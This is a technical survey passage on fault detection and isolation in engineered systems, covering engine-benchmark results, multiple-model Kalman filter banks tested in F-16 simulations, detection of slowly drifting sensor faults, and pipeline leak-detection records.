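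Such combinations can matter for safety. Suppose the input to the box is 1, sensor 1 reads 12 and sensor 2 reads 10. If sensor 1 reads 2 too high, the temperature is 10. But if the heater delivers 0.2 too much and sensor 2 reads 2 too low, the temperature is 12, the limit in the earlier safety example. Both explanations predict the same readings for every future input, so telling them apart requires outside evidence. An engineer might still prefer the single fault, judging that two independent faults are less likely.

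Consistency-based diagnosis usually lists components as suspects, but Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019), in *BRIDGE*, note that the list can also include model parameters. The coefficient 0.9 can then be a suspect, which makes "the model is wrong" a possible diagnosis. This is useful only if the engineer knows which physical property each parameter represents.

### The Linköping engine benchmark

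Researchers at Linköping University built a benchmark, LiU-ICE, from recordings of a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports the results of a 2024 competition. Entrants received a structural model with 94 equations but no parameter values, and about four hours of recordings from eight sensors and two actuator commands. The possible faults were a leak in the intake manifold and wrong readings from the intercooler pressure, manifold pressure or air flow sensor. The organisers kept back another 8.5 hours of recordings, mostly with fault sizes the entrants had not seen.

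The table gives average results on the held-back recordings. Isolation is the share of correct detections in which the entry ranked the true fault first.

| Team | False alarms | Detection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Bergamo | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Central South University, first team | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| Islamic Azad, Calabria and Catalonia | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
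| Central South University, second team | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| Fraunhofer and Victoria | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Most of these recordings contain only about two minutes of healthy running before the fault begins, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. Still, most entries were much better at detecting faults than at identifying them.

The Warsaw entry began with structural analysis, which did not work. Without parameter values, the residuals had to come from models trained on healthy data. Several minimal overdetermined sets contained the same measured signals but had different theoretical signatures. A model trained to predict one signal from the others would be the same for all these sets, so it was unclear which signature applied. In a second structural method, every partial model was sensitive to every fault. The entrant attributed these problems to feedback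 loops and the connections between parts of the engine, and used trained classifiers instead. The isolation classifier was 82.5% accurate on validation data from the training recordings, but the entry's isolation rate on the held-back data was 50.1%. Pill, Jung and colleagues report in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that training results were generally too optimistic in that competition.

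The Bergamo team, which had the best isolation rate, used a signature table. It fitted four small regression models, updated their coefficients continuously, and treated the changes as residuals. Published engine equations guided the choice of variables, but the team determined the signatures by looking at recordings of the faults. In the table below, an asterisk means the team disregarded that residual for that fault.

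| Residual | Intercooler pressure sensor | Manifold pressure sensor | Air flow sensor | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | * |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | * | * | 0 | 1 |

This is good evidence that signatures can work on a real engine, though only for four faults and with sensitivities the team measured rather than deduced. The table is not strongly isolating, because if residual 4 misses a leak, the remaining alarm can match the signature of a faulty air flow sensor. In the team's validation, the method misclassified the leak 17% of the time, about twice as often as any other fault.

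The winners of the 2025 competition also had trouble distinguishing the leak from the air flow sensor fault. In *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues chose four minimal overdetermined sets that could, in theory, isolate all four faults. With noisy data, thresholds and a signature table could not do so consistently, so the team trained a neural network to classify the residuals. For a 4-millimetre leak, the network gave the two faults almost equal average probabilities, about 34% each.

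The organisers then tested the entry on city driving, which was not in the training data. Averaged over the three sensor faults, the classifier gave the true fault a probability of 66%, compared with 78% on the earlier recordings, which it was trained on. Detection used a separate neural network trained on healthy driving. It transferred much less well, raising alarms during 91% of the fault-free recording. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to driving conditions unlike those in the training data. The engine was healthy, but the learned model of healthy behaviour was wrong for city driving. The system could only assign an alarm to one of the four faults or to an "unknown" fault, so it could not report that its own model was the problem.

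## Observer banks and multiple models

A single observer can detect a fault, but isolating it usually takes several observers running in parallel. If each observer uses a different set of sensors, each fault produces its own pattern across their residuals, as it does with structured residuals.

### Dedicated and generalised schemes

In the dedicated scheme, each observer uses one sensor. Clark (1978), in *Instrument Fault Detection*, tried it on a simulation of a hydrofoil boat's lateral control system. It detected 14 different instrument faults without false alarms and tolerated changes in two important physical parameters. Paul Frank's generalised scheme gives each observer every sensor except one. With three sensors, the signatures are:

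| What is wrong | Dedicated scheme | Generalised scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 100 | 011 |
| Sensor 2 | 010 | 101 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | 110 | 111 |
| A coefficient in the model | 111 | 111 |

The dedicated scheme can identify two faulty sensors at once, whereas in the generalised scheme any two faults disturb every residual. But a residual based on one sensor often responds only weakly to a fault. In the two coupled boxes, with sensor noise of 0.1, a lasting bias of 2 in sensor 1 shifts the shortest parity relation for that sensor alone by 0.06, or 0.3 standard deviations of the relation's noise. A relation that also uses the temperature of box 2 shifts by 0.4, or 3.1 standard deviations. If the plant has a third sensor, the generalised scheme can use this stronger relation.

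The dedicated scheme also requires each sensor's readings alone to be enough to determine the plant's whole state. Garcia and Frank (1996) describe a version without this requirement in *Analysis of a class of dedicated observer schemes to sensor fault isolation*. Clark and Setzer (1980) simplified the scheme to one Kalman filter, which used a single sensor to predict the readings of the boat's other sensors.

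Honeywell engineers were less successful with a simulated A-7D attack aircraft. Cunningham, Carlson and Hendrick report in *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy* (1977) that isolating a fault with only one sensor of each type was difficult at a reasonable computing load. They recommended flight tests with pairs of sensors, the arrangement NASA flew on the F-8.

A wrong coefficient generally disturbs every residual in either scheme, because all the observers run the same plant model. An actuator fault does the same. The pattern 111 therefore makes a single faulty sensor unlikely, but does not show that the dynamics are wrong.

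### One Kalman filter per hypothesis

Observers in a bank can also differ in their models. Multiple-model adaptive estimation, which D. T. Magill introduced in 1965, runs one Kalman filter for the healthy plant and one for each possible fault. All the filters receive the same commands and readings. The monitor gives each hypothesis a probability p and updates it with Bayes' rule after every reading:

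pₖ ← Lₖ pₖ / Σ Lⱼ pⱼ

Lₖ = exp(−½ rₖᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ rₖ) / √((2π)ᵐ |Sₖ|)

Here rₖ is the innovation of filter *k*, Sₖ is the covariance that the filter predicts for it, and *m* is the number of sensors. Lₖ is the likelihood of the new reading under hypothesis *k*. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one sensor feeds two filters, one that models the healthy system and one that models the faulty system, and both predict the same residual variance. For ten readings in a row, the healthy filter's residual is 1.0 standard deviation and the fault filter's is 0.2. Each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by exp(½ × (1.0² − 0.2²)), or 1.62, so ten readings multiply them by about 121. If the prior probability of a fault was 1%, its odds rise from 1:99 to 121:99, a probability of 55%. After 20 such readings, the probability would be above 99%.

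### Faults that begin during operation

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that one hypothesis has been true from the start. On a healthy plant, the probability of a fault keeps shrinking until the computer rounds it to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. Wald's sequential test has a similar problem in continuous monitoring.

The usual fix is to keep every probability from falling below a floor, often 0.001. This works much like the reset in Page's CUSUM. Starting from 0.001, the fault in the example would take 15 readings to become more probable than not.

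The interacting multiple-model filter, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published in 1988, explicitly models switching between hypotheses. The designer specifies the probability of switching from each hypothesis to every other between readings. Before every update, the algorithm uses these switching probabilities to adjust the probability of each hypothesis. It also restarts each filter from a weighted average of all the filters' estimates, so that a fault filter does not begin from a poor estimate when its fault occurs.

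At 50 readings a second, a failure rate of one per 100,000 hours is a switching probability of about 5.6 in 100 billion per reading. At that probability, the example fault would need nearly 50 readings to reach even odds. A switching probability of 0.1% would cut this to about a dozen, but would also make false alarms from noise more likely.

### The F-16 simulations

Peter Maybeck and his students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology applied multiple-model estimation to the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter. Two of their studies used 13 filters, one for the healthy aircraft and one for the complete failure of each of five control-surface actuators and seven sensors. Both studies were done entirely in simulation, at Mach 0.4 and 20,000 feet.

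Menke and Maybeck (1995), in *Sensor/Actuator Failure Detection in the Vista F-16 by Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation*, simulated the aircraft with a linearised model. The algorithm took about 0.2 seconds to identify a failed left stabilator, one of the tail surfaces, and 0.1 seconds to identify a failed angle-of-attack sensor. They report only one misidentification of a complete failure in more than 2,000 runs. In that run, the simulated pilot had applied the failed rudder, and the algorithm wrongly identified the yaw-rate sensor as the fault. Either fault would make the sensor show almost no yaw.

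Partial faults were harder to diagnose. When the rudder lost half its effectiveness, the probability split about equally between the healthy filter and the failed-rudder filter. This reasonably describes a half-working rudder, although neither hypothesis was true. When a sensor's noise variance rose by a factor of two to ten, detection was generally poor and sometimes took more than 3 seconds.

Menke and Maybeck also left out the term in Lₖ that contains |Sₖ|. A filter for a dead sensor models that sensor's output as pure noise, so the filter's predicted covariance is smaller. When several filters fitted about equally well, the full formula favoured the one with the smallest covariance, which caused false alarms of sensor failure. Without the term, the results still add up to 1, but they are no longer exact probabilities.

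Eide and Maybeck (1996), in *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16*, repeated the test in a detailed nonlinear simulation. With the earlier tuning, the algorithm produced too many false and missed alarms to be usable. They then increased the filters' assumed noise levels, which is called adding pseudonoise. Over ten runs of each case, the retuned algorithm identified all 12 failures without false alarms, though some detections became slower. Menke and Maybeck had warned against adding much pseudonoise, because it masks the difference between good and bad models.

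### The number of models

With 12 possible faults, a bank that covered every combination would need 4,096 filters, and one that allowed at most two faults would need 79. Both F-16 studies avoided running so many filters by adding hypotheses in stages. In the 1995 study, when one fault's probability had stayed above 0.9 for ten readings, the computer loaded a new bank. This bank had filters for that fault alone, for that fault paired with each of the other 11, and for the healthy aircraft, in case the first diagnosis was wrong. The computer never ran more than 13 filters at a time.

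This method depends on the first diagnosis and on some time passing between faults. In one of Menke and Maybeck's tests, a flaperon and a stabilator failed 0.1 seconds apart. The algorithm found the stabilator failure but missed the flaperon failure, although it had identified both when they were half a second apart. Three other pairs of faults caused no such difficulty.

Uncertain coefficients also multiply the number of models. Covering three coefficients at ten values each takes 1,000 filters, before adding any faults.

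### When no model in the bank is right

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed models, so it cannot reject the whole list. If every model is wrong, most of the probability usually goes to the one whose predictions are closest to the data. A probability of 99.9% then means only that this model fits much better than the others.

Suppose the heated box has a coefficient of 0.92, but the bank contains only a healthy model whose coefficient is 0.9 and a model in which the heater delivers 0.2 too much. The sensor is exact, and the only noise is random draughts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows each filter's average residual in standard deviations.

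| Temperature | Healthy model | Heater-fault model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 |

At 20, each reading adds an average of 6 to the log-odds of a heater fault, which multiplies the odds by about 400. The monitor soon reports a heater fault with near certainty, even though the heater-fault model's predictions are off by two standard deviations.

The simplest remedy is an absolute test of the most probable model, such as a chi-square test on its filter's residuals. For a correct model, the sum of the squared, normalised residuals over ten readings exceeds 29.6 only 0.1% of the time. The heater-fault model's sum averages 50 at 20, so the monitor can report that no model on the list fits. But at 10, the heater-fault model predicts perfectly and passes the test.

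The test should also reject residuals that are too small. In the earlier example, the fault filter's ten squared residuals add up to 0.4. A correct model would produce a total that low about twice in a million trials. The filter's assumed noise is probably too large, so the 55% is unreliable.

Pseudonoise weakens the absolute test. If the heater-fault filter assumed twice the real noise, its total at 20 would average only 12.5, and it would usually pass. Eide and Maybeck encountered this trade-off. With pseudonoise, even the correct filter's residuals did not generally have the properties that theory predicts. A failed sensor was still recognisable from its own residual, but most actuator failures produced no such definite sign.

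Eide and Maybeck also flew the simulated aircraft away from the design condition, where even a healthy aircraft matched none of the 13 models. The algorithm worked acceptably only within a region of about 0.03 Mach by 3,000 feet, and false alarms set that limit. The bank was in effect detecting that its dynamics were wrong, but it could only attribute the mismatch to broken components. They proposed adjusting the models continuously with flight condition.

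Another remedy is to add a hypothesis for "something else", with deliberately vague predictions. In the box, this could be the healthy model with five times the noise. When the healthy model is right, the vague model loses probability because it spreads its predictions too widely. With the box at 20 and a true coefficient of 0.92, ten readings typically favour the vague model over the heater fault by about 250 to 1. This works only if the formula for Lₖ includes the |Sₖ| term, since without it the vague model would gain probability even on a healthy plant.

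Set-based methods can directly reject every hypothesis on the list. Sheikhi and colleagues describe monitors that compute a separate set for each hypothesis. A reading that is inconsistent with every set rules out all the hypotheses, provided the designer's bounds are right.

### Inputs designed to separate hypotheses

Sometimes the data fit several hypotheses because the plant's behavior so far doesn't distinguish them, as when the heated box sits at zero with no heat going in. Active diagnosis adds a test input that makes the hypotheses predict different outputs. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* is about finding the smallest such input.

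Nikoukhah, Campbell and colleagues (2000), in *Auxiliary signal design for robust multi-model identification*, call an input proper if it always reveals which of two models is correct, assuming one of them is. Suppose the two models of the heated box have coefficients of 0.9 and 0.92, and the draught and the sensor error are each at most 0.05. Two successive readings are certain to separate the models only if the box is above 14.5, which exceeds the earlier safety limit of 12. If the controller holds the temperature constant for long enough, a temperature above 5.5 is sufficient, because a persistent difference builds up while the effect of sensor error stays small. The test can then be run safely, but the controller has to keep the temperature fixed for diagnosis.

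The choice of input can greatly affect how long it takes to detect a fault. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis (2024)* tested 196 constant inputs in simulation. The same fault took one step to detect with some inputs and at least 42 steps with others.

In *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of six masses joined by springs. Within a limit on input power, they chose the forces that would make a loss of stiffness easiest to detect with a generalised likelihood ratio test. The thresholds allowed false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. The table compares normal operation with their best method, which recalculated the input after every measurement.

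| Loss of stiffness | Detected without test input | Detected with test input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in three known springs | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5% in one unknown spring, under a changing load | 15% | 68% |
| 5% in one unknown spring, under a changing load | 100% | 100% |

For the larger fault, the average delay fell from 97 samples to 24. The simulated chain matched its model except for the fault and random noise. On a real plant, the same forces could also magnify the effect of a small error that had been in the model's stiffness value from the start, which would help only if the aim was to check the dynamics.

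Marseglia and Raimondo note that recalculating the input at each step improves performance but can take too much computation for many applications. Their method does part of the calculation in advance.

The F-16 results depended on active diagnosis too. Menke and Maybeck used deliberate pilot commands and small oscillations of the control surfaces, called dither, because the filters could barely distinguish the hypotheses in steady flight. Continuous sine waves worked best, since short pulses revealed a failure only when the next pulse arrived. Menke and Maybeck tried to keep the dither too weak for a pilot to notice, but lacked the data to confirm that pilots would accept it. After an actuator failed, the remaining surfaces moved the aircraft less, so detecting a second failure often required stronger dither. They suggested letting the pilot switch the dither off, though this would reduce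 the monitor's ability to find faults in steady flight.

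## Slow faults that look like model error

In the F-16 and spring-chain simulations, each fault reached full size between one reading and the next. Wear, fouling and sensor drift, which engineers call incipient faults, start near zero and grow, sometimes over months. At first, such a fault is smaller than the model errors the designer has agreed to tolerate, so a monitor that raises no alarm is working as designed.

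### A drifting sensor in the heated box

Take the heated box with the bounds from the set-based monitor. The disturbance and the sensor error are each at most 0.05, the observer gain is 0.4, and the healthy residual stays within 0.19. The sensor now develops a bias that grows by 0.01 per step. The observer keeps correcting its estimate towards the bad readings, so after *k* steps the bias is 0.01k, but the residual has shifted by only about

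0.002k + 0.016

An alarm is certain once the residual shifts by more than 0.38, which is twice the healthy limit. That takes about 182 steps, and by then the sensor reads 1.82 too high. A sudden bias of the same size would shift the residual by the full 1.82 at the first reading.

| How the bias arrives | Steps until an alarm is certain | Bias by then |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0 | Anything above 0.38 |
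| 0.1 per step | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 per step | 182 | 1.82 |
| 0.001 per step | 1,892 | 1.89 |

The figures in the table come from testing each reading separately. Testing the readings together rules out some of the combinations of noise and disturbance that could hide the drift, which shortens the longest time it can stay hidden from 182 steps to about 150. If the noise and disturbance vary at random, half the readings are over the limit by step 87. The delay can still matter. If the sensor drifts low instead, and a controller holds its reading at 11, the real temperature passes the safety limit of 12 after 100 steps.

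Tolerating model error makes the delay longer. Allowing for any coefficient between 0.88 and 0.92 at a temperature of 10 raises the healthy limit to 0.59. An alarm is then certain only after about 580 steps, when the sensor reads 5.8 too high.

Fouling can produce almost the same record as a drifting sensor. Suppose dirt on the outside of the box insulates it and raises the coefficient by 0.0001 per step, with the temperature at 10. The residual then shifts by 0.002k − 0.004, which has the same slope as the shift from the drifting sensor. Neither fault produces the initial jump that identified a sudden sensor fault, so an engineer can barely tell the two apart from this residual.

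### Longer averages

Averaging the residual over 20 readings cuts the 182 steps to about 120, because the sensor noise mostly cancels out. Averaging over 100 readings cuts them only to about 153, because the average then includes many readings from when the fault was small. No averaging window can guarantee an alarm before about step 102, because averaging doesn't remove a steady draught of 0.05.

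If the noise were random and the model exact, waiting would help more. The evidence from a steadily growing fault increases roughly as the cube of time, so a fault that grows ten times more slowly takes only about 4.6 times as long to detect. But a long average is equally sensitive to small errors in the model. With independent noise in the box, an average over 100 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.006. A coefficient that was wrong by 0.001 from the start would shift that average by 0.02 at a temperature of 10, more than three standard deviations.

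The wind-farm simulation in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* shows how much model error can raise a test statistic even when there is no fault. If the model were exact and the noise as assumed, the statistic would average no more than 8 on a healthy turbine. The actual healthy averages for the seven turbines ranged from 166 to 254. The researchers set a cautious threshold for each turbine, then applied the highest of the seven, roughly 40 to 60 times the healthy averages, to the whole farm.

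The next table breaks down the earlier results, which had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. It omits two of the nine faults, both of them frozen signals.

| Fault | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch actuator offset | 3 degrees | Detected in 0.5 s |
| Pitch actuator gain | 10% | Detected in 1.8 s |
| Generator torque offset | 1,000 newton metres | Detected in 6.3 s |
| Pitch sensor gain | 10% | Missed in 48 s |
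| Generator speed sensor gain | 5% | Missed in 36 s |
| Power sensor gain | 10% | Missed in 13 s |
| Pitch sensor drift | 0.00004 degrees per second | Detected in 0.1 s |

The last row, the only slow fault, is hard to believe. At the listed rate, the sensor would be off by four millionths of a degree after 0.1 seconds and by less than two thousandths when the fault ended. The same detector missed a 10% error in another pitch sensor. A misprinted slope or unit seems more likely than a detector that sensitive, so the row is poor evidence about drift. A CUSUM built for the pitch system caught the 10% error about 12 seconds after it began.

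### Estimating the parameter that drifts

Instead of waiting for a residual to grow, a monitor can estimate the suspect coefficient continuously and watch it move. This works only if the input varies enough. Suppose both the heat-retention coefficient *a* and the heater's effectiveness *b* are unknown:

y⁺ = a y + b u

When the box has settled at 10 under an input of 1, the data give only one equation, 10a + b = 10. The (a, b) pairs (0.9, 1), (0.92, 0.8) and (0.88, 1.2) all satisfy it. Settling the box at 5 under an input of 0.5 gives the same equation divided by two, so readings at more steady temperatures can't show which pair is correct. As with the heater that delivered 25% too much, the engineer needs readings taken while the box is warming up or cooling down.

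Control theorists call an input with enough variety persistently exciting. An input is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix whose columns are all its runs of L successive values has linearly independent rows. A constant input reaches only order 1, and a single sine wave reaches order 2, which is enough for the two unknowns in the box.

Sheikhi and colleagues describe the same requirement for estimating parameter faults in general, and add that richer signals reduce the bias and variance of the estimate when there is noise. They also warn that an additive fault and a parameter fault entering by the same route can't be separated without assuming something about how each varies over time. One such assumption is that the faults are constant for long stretches, which is nearly true of wear over a short window. A filter that builds on a design for such faults estimated combined additive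 and parameter faults in the steering of a Renault test car within 0.15 seconds.

In the spring-chain simulation by Münster and colleagues, the 0.5% loss of stiffness in three known springs was harder to detect when it began later. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, when the loss began halfway through the 16-second run, normal operation revealed it in 36% of runs, after an average of 5.5 seconds, while the best designed input revealed it in 99%, after 3.5 seconds. The evidence grows roughly with the square of the fault's size. By their measure, a full run of normal operation could supply about 125 times as much evidence of a 5% loss as of a 0.5% loss. All these losses were sudden, and a gradual loss would have left less evidence in the same time.

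### A detectability condition for growing faults

Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini (2002), in *A robust detection and isolation scheme for abrupt and incipient faults*, treated sudden and gradual faults in one framework. They multiply the fault's effect by a factor that starts at zero and approaches 1:

β(t) = 1 − exp(−α (t − T₀))

Here T₀ is the time the fault begins. A large α gives a sudden fault, and a small α gives an incipient one, which develops slowly. The designer supplies a bound on the model error, and the threshold at each moment is the largest residual that an error within the bound could cause.

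The monitor also contains an adaptive approximator, such as a neural network, that can learn the shape of the fault. A dead zone switches the learning off until the residual crosses the threshold. This keeps the approximator from learning a small fault before the monitor detects it.

Their detectability condition guarantees an alarm when the fault's effect, after passing through the observer's error equation, exceeds twice the largest effect that the allowed model error could have. This generalizes the 0.38 rule. In the heated box, a heater fault that grows towards 0.3 with α = 0.01 meets the condition after about 100 steps, but one that levels off at 0.19 never does.

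Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou, in *A Robust Fault Detection and Isolation Scheme*, extended the approach to discrete-time plants whose sensors measure only some of the states. Their threshold also rules out false alarms, provided the bound on the model error is right. Whether the scheme detects a slow fault therefore depends mostly on that bound. A bound large enough to cover a year's normal wear will also cover a year's abnormal drift of the same size.

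### Comparing whole distributions

A worn part may make the residual more scattered without moving its average. To catch either change, a monitor can compare the recent distribution of the residual with one recorded on the healthy plant. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions. For Gaussian residuals, in units where the healthy mean is 0 and the healthy standard deviation is 1, it is

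D = ½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the recent window. If only the mean changes, D is μ²/2, the same quantity that sets the shortest possible delay in Lorden's theorem.

With 100 independent readings in the window, D exceeds about 0.07 on a healthy plant only 0.1% of the time. A 30% increase in the scatter gives a D of 0.08, as does a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the mean, even if no single reading looks unusual. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) applies this test to the innovations of a Kalman filter to catch attackers who keep each residual within its normal limits. Slow wear poses a similar problem, except that nobody is adjusting it to stay below the threshold.

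If the system moves to conditions that the healthy recording doesn't cover, D can rise just as it would from wear and cause a false alarm. Parity relations estimated from data have the same problem.

Monitors can also track a quantity other than the residual. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) tracks a measure of stability in a flying vehicle whose inertial sensors have a slowly growing bias. The measure crossed its threshold an average of 6.8 seconds before instability became visible in the flight path. At that point the median position error was still under 0.12 metres, and conventional residual monitors had raised no alarm. The 6.8 seconds is the warning time before visible instability, not the delay after the fault began, and its usefulness also depends on the false-alarm rate.

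### Models that learn the fault

Engineers often let a model adapt, because a fixed one goes out of date. In *Staying Alive*, Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025) explain that a neural network trained on plant data usually does not capture slow drift, because the training recording is short compared with the drift and noise hides the drift's effect over that time. They propose continually updating the few network weights that contribute most to the prediction error. In four case studies, this kept the model at least as accurate as conventional fine-tuning did, and each update took much less time.

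An update of this kind assumes that the plant has changed and the readings are right. In the heated box, suppose a controller holds the sensor reading at 10 while the bias grows to 1.82. The true temperature is then 8.18 and the command is 0.818. Re-estimating the model's coefficient from these data gives 0.918, which predicts the readings perfectly, so the residual is zero even though the sensor is badly wrong. The new coefficient is also still between 0.88 and 0.92.

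Simpler forms of adaptation have the same weakness. Suppose the monitor subtracts from the residual a running average that moves 5% of the way towards each new value. If the sensor drifts by 0.01 per step, the corrected residual settles at 0.04 and stays there, whether the sensor's error is 1 or 100.

Some methods adapt in response to anomalies. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), several recent anomalies can trigger an update that adds a new pattern to the model of normal behaviour. This is sensible when a factory starts making a new product, but when a bearing is wearing out, the update would remove the warning that the repeated anomalies provide.

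Labeled data reduces the risk that an adaptive monitor will learn to treat a fault as normal operation. *Experimental Demonstration of Online Learning-Based Concept Drift Adaptation for Failure Detection* (2026) compared fixed and continuously updated classifiers on data from optical networks. The updated classifiers recovered after the data drifted, with accuracy up to 70% better than that of the fixed ones. But they learned from examples labeled as failures, so they could adapt without making this mistake. A residual monitor on a working plant rarely has such labels.

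### Keeping a frozen model

A compromise is to run an adaptive model alongside a frozen one. The adaptive model follows the plant closely, so its residual can have a tight threshold for sudden faults. The frozen model keeps its coefficients from commissioning, and the gap between the two models indicates how much the plant's behavior appears to have changed since then.

For the heated box, the engineer might set an alarm to go off when the adaptive coefficient differs from the original 0.9 by more than 0.02. The drifting sensor triggers this alarm at step 200, whereas an alarm based on the adaptive residual alone would never go off. The alarm wrongly suggests that the dynamics have changed, but it prompts someone to investigate. Checking the sensor against a calibrated thermometer would then reveal the drift.

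Engineers need to replace the frozen model after a repair or a deliberate modification, but each replacement can erase the record of earlier drift. Suppose the coefficient rises by 0.015 before every annual service, and each time the engineers adopt the new value as the reference. After three years it has gone from 0.900 to 0.945, yet no comparison with the reference has shown a change of more than 0.02. Keeping the original model as well as the latest reference lets the engineers measure the total change.

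### Whether ageing is a fault

Researchers disagree about how a monitor should treat slow changes that do no immediate harm. Sheikhi and colleagues list hardware degradation among the sources of faults, so by their definition an ageing part can be faulty before it stops working. Hammond and colleagues assume that physical systems naturally change, and they think the model should follow gradual drift. Under Nyberg and Frisk's definition, whether a slow change is a fault depends on what someone has decided to permit.

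That decision depends on the purpose of the alarm. Suppose dirt has raised the box's coefficient from 0.9 to 0.915. A maintenance planner might note the trend and schedule a cleaning. An operator who wants to know whether the heater works would call an alarm false, because the heater is fine and the box still reaches its temperature.

A safety guarantee holds only if its proof covers the new coefficient. If the proof assumes exactly 0.9, the guarantee no longer holds after ordinary ageing, even though every component is within its specification. Adapting the monitor's model to 0.915 would clear the alarm, but it would not restore the guarantee unless someone also recalculated the controller's limits for the new coefficient.

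## The record in process plants and pipelines

Small pipeline leaks are hard to detect for much the same reason as slow drift. A leak can remove a little liquid every day for months, and small errors in the meters and the model can produce the same apparent loss. *49 C.F.R. § 195.444* requires most US pipelines that carry hazardous liquids, such as crude oil and jet fuel, to have an effective system for detecting leaks. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), prepared for the federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, examined these systems and their record.

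### Mass balance

Liquid that enters a sound pipe either leaves it or stays inside. Over any period, the residual is therefore:

R = V_in − V_out − ΔV_pack

Meters at the two ends measure V_in and V_out. The last term is the change in line pack, the amount of liquid stored in the pipe. Line pack rises with pressure because pressure compresses the liquid and stretches the pipe wall. All three volumes have to be expressed at the same temperature and pressure.

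Suppose a pipeline carries 100,000 barrels a day, or about 4,170 an hour, and a rise in pressure packs an extra 50 barrels into it. If the monitor ignores this change in line pack, 50 barrels appear to be missing. That is 1.2% of the flow over an hour, but 0.05% over a day. A longer balancing period makes the error a smaller share of the flow, but also lets a real leak run for longer before the alarm.

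Lengthening the period helps only until meter errors dominate. Shaw and colleagues put the combined uncertainty of a good metering system at about 1% of flow. On this pipeline, a leak of 1,000 barrels a day could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Real-time transient models

Simple balances work badly when the flow is changing. While the pipeline runs, a real-time transient model solves the equations of fluid motion to estimate the pressure and temperature at every point. Engineers can subtract the predicted pressures and flows from the measured ones to get an ordinary residual. They can also use the model to calculate the line pack for the mass balance.

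Using both the pressure and mass-balance residuals could help distinguish a leak from a wrong model. If the oil is more viscous than specified in the model, the measured pressures will differ from the predicted ones, but in steady flow the mass entering the pipeline will still equal the mass leaving it. A leak large enough for the meters to detect changes both residuals.

A transient model detects a given leak sooner than a simple balance, but the meters still limit how small a leak it can detect. Specialists must also configure and maintain the model, and Shaw and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated one is very unreliable. Six of the nine liquid-pipeline operators they interviewed used transient models. All nine also relied on simple pressure and flow limits, which at best detect large ruptures.

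### Why thresholds rise

Starting a pump or switching from one product to another changes the line pack quickly, and any error in the calculated change adds directly to the residual. Operators often respond to the resulting false alarms by widening the limits. According to Shaw and colleagues, this can leave very few alarms, so the system reports only large ruptures.

Some systems apply Wald's sequential test to the imbalance. Engineers usually adjust the test over two or three weeks of supposedly leak-free operation until no alarms sound. They rarely calculate its thresholds from chosen error rates. Three weeks without a false alarm shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about one a week, at 95% confidence. A leak already present during those weeks becomes part of the baseline.

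German rules require two independent leak detection systems based on different physical principles, and at least one system that works during transients. US pipeline operators very rarely install more than one system.

### Who noticed the leaks

Shaw and colleagues counted 197 releases along the routes of hazardous-liquid pipelines between January 2010 and early July 2012. The table shows who or what first identified each one. Large releases are those from the pipe itself that exceeded the average of 29,230 gallons. SCADA is the control system that collects readings from the line and lets staff operate its pumps and valves.

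| First to identify the release | All 197 | 28 large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-detection software or SCADA data | 23 | 11 |
| Control-room staff | 10 | 2 |
| Members of the public | 45 | 3 |
| Emergency responders | 14 | 5 |
| Company staff and contractors on the ground | 42 | 6 |
| Air patrols | 10 | 1 |
| Others, including people who caused the damage | 21 | 0 |
| Not recorded | 32 | 0 |

Frosch (2012), in *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, reported in the *New York Times* that control rooms had identified 17% of leaks on hazardous-liquid lines. The study gives that figure, which combines the first two rows of the table and represents 33 of 197 releases. Control-room staff account for 5%, and software and SCADA data for 12%. Because the incident form puts software and SCADA data in one category, this count doesn't show how many leaks the software found first.

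The form also records whether the software helped. The software was working during 86 of the releases and assisted in detecting 17 of them, or 20%. The study's summary describes the software as "the leak identifier" in those 17 cases, which is stronger than the wording in the body of the study.

The small size of many releases explains much of the poor result. Half of the releases from the pipe itself were 1,004 gallons (about 24 barrels) or less. On the example pipeline, 24 barrels is 0.6% of an hour's flow, well within the meters' error. Inside Climate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology* found a similar pattern in a longer record, where 76% of spills between 2002 and July 2012 were smaller than 30 barrels. An industry consultant told the reporters that a well-designed system usually finds a major rupture in much less than ten minutes.

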